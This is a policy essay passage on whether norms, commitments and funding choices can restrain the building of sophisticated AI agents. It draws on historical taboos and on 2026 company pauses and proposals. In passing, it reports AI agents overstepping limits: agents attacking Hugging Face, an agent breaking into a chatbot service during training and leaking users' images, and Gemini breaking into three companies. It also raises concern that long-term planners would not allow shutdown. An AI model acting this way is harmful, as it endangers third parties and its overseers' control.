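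The norm against mirror life began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. The group asked researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt, but wanted work on mirror-image molecules to continue because some could become useful drugs. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. The case so far shows that researchers will give up a goal of their own early on, but nobody has yet had to turn down a finished product.

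### How agents differ

The nuclear taboo is against use, so a country can keep a weapon in a silo for decades without breaking it. A norm against sophisticated agents has to cover at least some building and testing, because testing an agent means running it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and a norm that covered only commercial release would have permitted those tests. Building an agent is also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

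The biological weapons case is closer in this respect, because a factory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, just as a company that offers a permitted chat assistant can privately put a scaffold around the same model. Outsiders would have trouble telling permitted from prohibited use in either case, although a scaffolded agent sold to the public would be easy to find.

Agents also differ from all six cases in how much people would have to give up. Companies already sell them, and programmers rely on them every day. No recombinant DNA industry existed to object when Berg and his colleagues called for a pause, and no company was selling cloned babies when governments banned reproductive cloning. For a norm against agents to hold, developers would have to stop building something that pays their salaries, and customers would have to accept a product they may find worse.

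The harm from agents is less obvious as well. Campaigners against land mines could show photographs of injured children. Most people who use a coding agent have only seen it write code, and the worst outcomes that Cohen and others fear have not happened. The 2026 incidents gave advocates concrete examples, but a breach of a company's servers doesn't horrify people the way a burned city does.

### Restraint that cost little

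People tend to remember the taboos that lasted and may give them too much credit. Biological weapons seemed to offer the United States little, and hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, so both technologies might have gone unused even without a taboo.

Restraint is stronger evidence of an effective norm when the technology is attractive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people leave an unattractive technology alone 90% of the time without an effective norm and 95% of the time with one. Someone who is 50% confident that there is an effective norm, and then sees restraint, should become only 51% confident. If people leave an attractive technology alone 10% of the time without an effective norm and 50% of the time with one, the same observation should raise their confidence from 50% to 83%.

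Of the six cases, only the use of nuclear weapons comes close to the second kind, because military leaders wanted the option and pressed for it. This makes it the best evidence that a norm can restrain powerful people, though even this case is hard to interpret because deterrence could also explain the restraint.

The norm against in vitro fertilization failed. In the early 1970s prominent scientists and ethicists objected to the procedure, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the researchers developing it. The first baby was born healthy in 1978, and the procedure has since led to more than ten million births. The objections lost much of their force once couples saw that it worked and wanted it themselves. A taboo on AI agents may fail the same way, since many people already use them without trouble.

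### Conditions for a lasting taboo

The most consistent pattern across the cases is that taboos held when people did not have to give up much. The norm against cloning held where there were few buyers, and biologists accepted the Asilomar pause because it was short. However, a norm also changes behavior least when people have little to give up.

There is fairly good support for the idea that breaches must be visible. The Soviet Union observed the norm against nuclear use during the same years in which it broke the ban on biological weapons. Using a nuclear weapon would have brought immediate condemnation and possibly retaliation, whereas the laboratories stayed hidden until scientists defected. The two norms also differ in other ways, and one of them forbids use while the other forbids production, so visibility may not explain the whole difference. (Arms-control inspectors try to make production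 visible too, with mixed success.)

A clear line helps a taboo hold, but it isn't enough. It made the nuclear norm easier to defend against proposals for limited use. It also let scientists condemn He Jiankui without arguing about whether he had crossed it, but it didn't stop him. The evidence that punishment helps is similarly modest. His prison sentence may have deterred others, but no case shows what would have happened without it.

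The evidence for starting a taboo early is weak, though doing so seems sensible. The norm against creating mirror life is the clearest example of one that came well before the technology, but it is too recent to be strong evidence. The nuclear taboo developed after two cities had been destroyed, so a taboo that starts late can still hold.

Nobody can say how much each condition contributed, because there are only six cases and most of them met several conditions. A norm against all agents would meet very few of the conditions. A norm against the long-term planners that Cohen describes has better prospects, because nobody sells those yet and companies would only be giving up a product they hope to have. Advocates would still need a limit that engineers can recognize before they cross it, and the engineers' colleagues would need to report any breach before the system runs.

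## Building a norm among AI researchers and companies

Before a norm against sophisticated agents can spread, someone has to state it clearly, and people whom engineers respect have to support it publicly. Professional bodies and companies then have to adopt it, and someone has to check whether they comply. Campaigners have been good at writing appeals and collecting signatures, but adoption and monitoring have gone much less well.

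### What the open letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* also lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

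Two months later, the heads of the major AI companies did sign a declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the letter, it didn't ask them to do anything in particular.

The institute tried different wording in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. By the following September, lawmakers in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though that summer's hacking incidents may have done more than the statement to prompt them.

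The 2023 letter gave engineers a fairly definite limit, GPT-4, although rivals had to guess exactly where that was because OpenAI had not published the model's size or how much computing power it took to train. The 2025 statement is easier to support because nobody has to stop anything until they are about to build superintelligence, and companies can disagree about when that is.

A third appeal, in July 2026, was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used almost the same phrase for his September essay. He wrote in it that progress "will still seem fast" at the slower pace he wants. A broken promise to slow down is harder to detect than a broken promise to stop, because outsiders can't easily disprove a company's claim that it would otherwise have moved faster.

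Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement bases its limit on how agentic a system is. A company could have followed the letter and still built increasingly elaborate scaffolds around GPT-4, but training a better predictor would have violated it, even if that predictor had no goals.

### Other ways to word it

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to stop treating artificial general intelligence as their shared goal. They describe several traps this creates. For example, people can seem to agree on a goal when they mean different things by the term, and incentives or luck can decide which goals the field adopts, regardless of merit. They want researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

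This norm would take little effort to follow, and it could change which work wins prizes and attracts students. But it wouldn't rule out agents, because building one can be a specific goal, such as "an agent that does a software engineer's job for a month without help".

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman have described a scenario in which autonomous general systems become taboo. Such a taboo is closer to what opponents of sophisticated agents want, because it allows self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and general assistants that only answer questions. It has the same problem with scaffolds, since anyone can use one to make such an assistant autonomous.

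Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed a stricter rule. He told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Cohen would probably accept this wording, because he thinks nobody can make that case for a sufficiently capable long-term planner. Altman evidently thinks OpenAI can make it for the systems it is training now. Even if both endorse the norm, it doesn't settle what either may build until they agree on who judges the case.

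Engineers need a norm that describes a specific act, such as "We don't leave agents running online for more than a day without a human decision." An engineer would know when a manager was asking them to break that rule, though it is much less stirring than a call to keep control of the future and would probably collect fewer signatures.

### Insiders who speak up

Engineers are more likely to listen to other engineers than to campaigners. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After press reports about these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI,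 has pledged to donate his equity.

It is hard to predict how much a resignation will achieve. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), and his argument can be applied to a company. Suppose 100 engineers all privately oppose a project. One will object alone, another will object once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first objection sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and eventually all 100 have objected. But if the engineer who needed one other person to object first needs two instead, nobody follows the first engineer, even though the engineers' opinions are almost identical in both cases.

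Zvi thought in *AI #189* that a cascade of this kind was under way in October 2026, and counted David Robinson's resignation and a day of testimony in New York City among the signs. The same passage mentions that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. Whatever the reasons, the firings may have made colleagues who were thinking of speaking more reluctant to do so.

Employees who stay at a company can sometimes influence its policies more than those who leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025, less than seven years later.

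### The case for stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants ordinary people to enforce the norm. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023), he argues that if the public comes to see AGI development as evil, researchers will face disapproval from friends and family, and investors and business partners will keep their distance. He thinks this could happen faster than regulation and could cross borders more easily.

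Stigma would penalize developers without requiring anyone to inspect a data center. But most people can't tell a company that builds AI systems for long-term planning from a laboratory that builds them for prediction, so LawZero's staff might face the same disapproval as the people whose work they hope to replace.

A more serious objection is that stigma might drive out cautious engineers more than others. Suppose a company has 40 cautious engineers and 60 others, and stigma drives out half of the cautious ones and a tenth of the rest. That leaves 20 cautious engineers and 54 others. Losing about a quarter of its engineers should slow the company down, but the cautious share has fallen from 40% to 27%. This should worry anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on the people inside the company. It looks better to someone who, like Cohen, thinks nobody knows how to make such agents safe.

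People who promote a stigma can also become targets of one. According to Zvi, opponents of the AI safety movement were attacking its members personally in the autumn of 2026 to make the issue a matter of political loyalty. If they succeed, one political camp might treat building agents as shameful while the other treats it as patriotic. Engineers could then avoid the stigma by choosing friends who approve of their work.

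### What professional bodies could enforce

Computing already has a professional norm that would restrict some agents if anyone applied it strictly. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its operators should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. This rule covers deployment but not testing.

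The association's power is limited too. A member it expels loses access to some journals and conference discounts but can keep working, because programmers don't need to be members. A doctor who loses a medical license, by contrast, has to stop practicing.

Conferences have more influence over researchers who want to publish. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sends papers that raise ethical concerns to special reviewers. It could ask authors who test agents to report the longest time the agent ran without a human decision, which networks it could reach, and who could stop it. Reviewers could reject a paper whose tests broke agreed limits, much as a medical journal rejects a trial that had no ethical approval. This would do little about the most capable agents, because companies don't need to publish how they build them.

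A professional body may be most useful if it gives people somewhere to report a plan like He Jiankui's before anyone carries it out. An engineer who learns that a team plans to leave an agent running over a weekend has a few days at most to report it, so the office that takes the report must be able to reach someone with the authority to stop the run.

### What polls measure

Advocates often cite polls as proof that the norm already exists among the public. When the Future of Life Institute published the 2025 statement, it also released a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines two answers, and people who chose the first might welcome superintelligence once it was proven safe and controllable. The institute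 was also campaigning for the position that the majority chose, so a survey from a neutral organization would be more convincing.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

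Researchers are more divided about speed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. They asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 27% chose the current rate, 35% a slower one and 38% a faster one. A norm of going slower would therefore have had to persuade most of the profession when the survey was run in late 2023, though opinions may have changed since the breaches of 2026.

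Opposition to data centers doesn't necessarily reflect opposition to AI agents. In a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, fewer than half of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. People may object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills. Someone with those complaints would object just as much to a data center that ran only protein-structure predictors, and might not object to AI agents running elsewhere. Adding these people to the supporters of a ban would exaggerate how many want fewer agents. None of these surveys included a question about agents.

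### Anthropic's disappearing promises

Companies have made more specific commitments than the public or the profession has asked of them, but they have also changed those commitments. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. It had published capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included. Anthropic said that an October 2024 revision of the policy had superseded the promise.

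In February 2026 Anthropic removed a much more important promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise no longer applies in a close race, where it was most valuable because every developer is tempted to cut corners.

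In December 2024, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky defended early, vague commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He suggested that critics focus less on the commitments' lack of rigor and more on how often companies revise them and whether they eventually resolve the open questions. That seems reasonable for technical details such as which test to use. But rivals in a stag hunt can't have much confidence in a promise to stop if the company that made it can delete it.

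### The pauses of late 2026

OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence of a norm, because OpenAI gave something up before its rivals did. But it came after a series of security failures. In one, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, relaying TechCrunch, an agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task and users' images leaked. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready for release, over what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures. By 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At the end of that month TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether the pause was continuing, and a norm is hard to uphold when outsiders can't tell whether a company is following it.

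No particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he wants made law. Anthropic is using the delay to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft and to improve alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

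Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, which it isn't doing, it would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before.

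The same report says Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day and funds had to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it's hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for caution.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. The post concedes that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A more damaging line in the prospectus, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that the call to pace the frontier "does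 not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a trial, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) makes clear. It gives human researchers time to study a new frontier model before they use it to build the next one. Safety and security research is exempt if Anthropic has found the model safe to use internally. The exemption is sensible, but a method that helps researchers supervise a model may also help them train a better one, and Anthropic decides which kind of work it is. (Amodei wants a law with a much longer wait.)

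In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, six weeks of slowdown matters mainly as a precedent that other companies might follow.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to cross a certain level of capability, measured partly by perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. This shared limit would replace separate promises.

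A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

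Pachocki published approximate values for OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, and Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 model on the same data. The last column converts each value into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
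| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

He writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. He therefore favors a limit on perplexity, which developers can measure before they know what to test for. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

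The biggest problem with using a perplexity limit as a norm against agents is that perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, yet in the almost three years between them, companies turned chatbots into agents that could work for hours. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have restricted almost none of this progress. It might even obstruct a safer alternative like Scientist AI, which is meant to predict extremely well, while a weaker model in a powerful scaffold would be allowed.

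Comparing different companies' scores is difficult too, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 200/250 = 0.80. If the other's splits it into 300, the result is 0.67. The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's next threshold, although it is no better. Microsoft's score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same data and the same way of making tokens. Dividing the loss by the text's length in bytes would solve this problem, but companies would still need a shared test text, and a company could cheat by training on it.

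Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either, because some of any text is unpredictable. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same change removes only 17%. Reaching a limit of 0.70 could therefore take a large improvement or a modest one.

Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, since they come from its internal code, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. On 30 November OpenAI proposed basing the conditions for passing the first threshold on how well people can monitor the models. It also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence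 Control Question* (2026), and said the details would matter a lot. OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* had already suggested a limit on the yearly growth of frontier capabilities in May 2023. Three and a half years later, OpenAI has a way to measure progress but still hasn't set a figure for the limit.

### Signs of a hollow norm

Some commitments change very little about what a company does. These signs are fairly easy to look for:

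- The company can decide for itself that an exception applies, or rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.
- Nobody has named the limit, so no one can say when a company has crossed it.
- The company hasn't given up any product, money or time that it would otherwise have had.

| Commitment | Named limit | Way out | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Inadequate safeguards at set capability levels | Anthropic rewrote it | Unclear |
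| OpenAI's September pause | No published end point | OpenAI decides when to resume | Training time |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic judges when safeguards are ready | Part of its lead |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Exempt research, and the trial can end | Small |
| OpenAI's proposed shared limit | None yet | The limit can rise as confidence grows | Publishing sensitive figures |

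A commitment can reasonably include a way out. Asilomar's rules became looser as evidence accumulated, and most scientists think that was right. But it matters who decides whether to use the way out, and in nearly every row of the table that decision belongs to the company.

Embedded evaluators could change that, but Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies may not volunteer bad news either. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. One funder is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for ways to help laboratories inspect one another. This may be worth funding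 because rivals have both the expertise and the motive to find a broken promise.

All five commitments are about how fast models improve or how capable they become, and none requires a company to build fewer agents. Around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched Dots, an always-on agent based on the earlier Astra model, and included it in a monthly subscription.

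## Redirecting research funding

OpenAI can sell an always-on agent by subscription, whereas Scientist AI has no customers yet. Engineers who would rather work on predictors or narrow tools therefore often need a government or foundation to fund that work. Funders can also refuse to pay for agents, although developers may find the money elsewhere.

Both choices follow the principle of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that if research continues, people will probably develop every important technology that is possible. In that case, funders can't prevent a dangerous technology forever, but they can affect which other technologies exist when it arrives.

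People acted on the principle long before it had a name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who tried to make wars of aggression impractical by teaching cities how to defend themselves.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) cite low-emission energy as a modern example of the approach and suggest that research funders apply it to AI. Besides delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk, funders can advance three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as a reliable off-switch would change an agent. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but limit the harm, as better-secured servers would. Substitutes, according to their post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, provide similar benefits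 with less risk. Advocates of tool AI hope it can be such a substitute for agents.

The approach works only if funders can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. (In the journal version, Sandbrink et al. (2024) renamed the approach "risk-sensitive innovation".)

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defense, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Containing an agent may be similarly difficult. If a network has 50 possible exits and each independently has a 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all 50 are secure is only about 61%. This is a reason to prefer substitutes for agents over attempts to contain them.

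### How a funder could apply the principle

Suppose a funder that wants to discourage sophisticated AI agents receives three proposals from biologists. The first team wants to build a model that predicts which enzyme variants survive heat, which is a substitute for an agent. The second wants to detect when an agent that controls laboratory equipment departs from its instructions, which is a safety technology. The third wants to build an agent that spends weeks running the whole enzyme search, which is the kind of system the funder wants to discourage.

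These labels are only a start, because a grant's value depends on how much it speeds up the predictor relative to the agent. If a grant brings the predictor forward by 12 months, and agent developers use the same methods to finish 3 months sooner, the predictor gains 9 months on the agent. If the agent arrives 15 months sooner, the grant has made things worse. This makes the detector hard to judge, because companies may deploy many more agents once they can monitor them.

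The funder should also ask who else would pay. If each $10 million project has an 80% chance of being funded by a company anyway, the funder spends an average of $50 million for each project that would not otherwise exist. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, canceled an £18 million competition in 2025 for a similar reason. The winner would have developed specialized machine learning for a safety project. The program's director at the time, David Dalrymple, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon "by default".

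Applicants need conditions they can check before they apply. A one-day limit on how long a system may run online without a human decision would be clear enough. The funder would also have to decide whether a team may use a coding agent to write a predictor's software. Forbidding this would probably slow the predictor's development without noticeably reducing demand for coding agents.

A grant condition can cover the project or the whole institution. If it covers only the project, a university can use the grant to build a predictor and private money to build an agent. A condition on the whole institution is much stronger, but some universities might turn down the grant.

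Funders can earmark part of the budget for narrow and non-agentic systems so that proposals for them don't compete directly with proposals for agents. Without the earmark, a review panel that scores proposals by how much work the system finishes without help will nearly always choose the agent.

The funder can also pay for results. It might promise to buy 1,000 licenses at $20,000 each for the first predictor that ranks enzyme variants accurately in a blind test. That would cost $20 million if a team succeeds and nothing if all of them fail. Governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar promise in 2009, committing $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. But only teams with other money can afford to try, so a funder that wants newcomers has to offer grants as well.

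Finally, someone has to find out how people used the research. The funder could set aside 2% of each grant to check, three years after the grant ends, which products use the results and whether any of those products are agents.

### What public money pays for now

Several public programs fund safer AI or AI for science, and most support work on agents to some degree. The first three amounts below come from LawZero (2026), ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The US Department of Energy announced the last amount in December 2025.

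| Program | Amount | Current aim | Supports agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Up to CAD 300 million from Canada and Germany | A predictor without goals of its own | Partly, through guardrails for them |
| Safeguarded AI (Britain) | £59 million | Mathematical proof that software and control systems are safe | Yes, agents write the proofs |
| Alignment Project (led by Britain) | Over £27 million in its first round | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Indirectly, by making them more trustworthy |
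| Genesis Mission (United States) | Over $320 million | Faster scientific discovery | Yes, by building them |

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is about $20 million a year. The new commitment will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero's announcement doesn't include a timetable or each country's share. If the full amount arrived over five years, it would be CAD 60 million a year, roughly double the original spending rate.

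The ministers quoted in LawZero's announcement talk about national sovereignty at least as much as safety. This makes funding easier to win, but a minister who mainly wants a strong domestic AI industry might later be just as happy to fund a domestic agent. Nvidia, which has donated computing resources to LawZero, also has a financial interest in agents because it sells chips to the people who build them.

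ARIA's program has moved further from the goal of fewer agents. It began in 2024 in the hope of showing that powerful AI could do useful work behind a mathematical "gatekeeper" and persuading the world to deploy such AI only that way. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current plan, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help fleets of AI agents prove that software does what its designers intended. The program ends in late 2027.

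Some of this work would be valuable even if no one built agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for an "Apollo project" that would include verifiably secure software and proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch. But ARIA also hopes to make AI safe in areas that currently require human oversight, according to its program page. If it succeeds, companies will have a good argument for removing approval steps. Someone who thinks agents are dangerous mainly because they are unreliable should welcome that. Cohen probably wouldn't, because a proof that a power-grid controller stays within safe limits doesn't show that a long-term planner would allow shutdown.

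The Alignment Project gave more than 60 projects grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. These companies would have little reason to renew their support if the project began funding research meant to replace agents, though their participation doesn't mean the research is biased. In February 2026 the government promised a second round, but the project has since said it is unlikely to run a similar program that year.

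Governments spend more on promoting AI use than on AI safety. Canada's 2026 AI strategy includes CAD 2.3 billion in spending, with CAD 130 million for commercializing AI research and CAD 50 million, about 2% of the total, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*).

The Genesis Mission resembles another part of Aguirre's Apollo project, a national investment in AI for science run by American research agencies. But in the November 2025 order creating it, President Trump asked for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. He could have directed the same scientists, data and computers towards predictors instead.

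### What happened when Washington withheld money

In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that scientists had created before his announcement. He didn't want taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. His administration had said that more than 60 lines were eligible, but only about 21 became available. The National Institutes of Health spent around $10 million on this research in 2002 and $42 million in 2007.

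Scientists could still create new stem-cell lines with non-federal money. In 2004 Harvard researchers announced 17 lines created with private funds. Later that year Californians approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years, or roughly $300 million a year, seven times what the federal government spent on embryonic cells in 2007. California's money also covered other types of stem cell, and lawsuits delayed much of it. Some laboratories bought duplicate equipment to keep federal and private projects apart.

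Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used publication data to measure the effect of Bush's policy in *Growing Stem Cells*. They estimated that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came mainly from researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

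The limit therefore delayed the research, and the scientists with the best connections found ways around it. A similar limit on agents would probably cause a shorter delay, because private money is already available. It might also leave universities with less experience with agents than companies have, which would make independent criticism harder.

Stem-cell research also produced a substitute for embryonic cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and human versions followed a year later. Many researchers could then avoid using embryos altogether. The discovery did more to ease the conflict than the American funding rule had, but it was made in Japan, so it would be a stretch to credit the rule with it.

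The second precedent concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. The agency ended the pause in December 2017, and a government panel began reviewing risky proposals case by case, though it reviewed only a handful in the following years.

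Those reviews applied to research that the health department funded. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus with an early version of the virus. In one test, the combined virus killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the early version killed all of the mice it infected. Federal officials asked why the university had not consulted them, and it replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

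Current policy is based on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, one day before broader rules from the Biden administration were due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a replacement policy, and the National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy. The order also required them to plan for research that receives no federal funding. Institutions that break the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

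That threat is much stronger than refusing one grant, because a large American medical school could hardly operate without federal money. For the same reason, it would work on a university that builds agents. It would have little effect on OpenAI, which doesn't depend on research grants. The 2014 pause also had an advantage that a pause on agents would lack, since experiments on dangerous viruses require special laboratories, and governments pay for most of those laboratories.

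### Two and a half hours of investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures that the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter results. If governments moved $200 million a year from agents to alternatives, that would equal

$200 million / $725 billion ≈ 0.03%

of the companies' plans. The four companies would spend that much in about two and a half hours.

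This comparison is a little unfair, because the companies' figure includes buildings and equipment for services unrelated to agents. But even if only a tenth of it supports agents, $200 million is less than 0.3% of that tenth. Individual start-ups can also raise more than a public program spends. Advanced Machine Intelligence, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That amount would fund a program of $200 million a year for five years.

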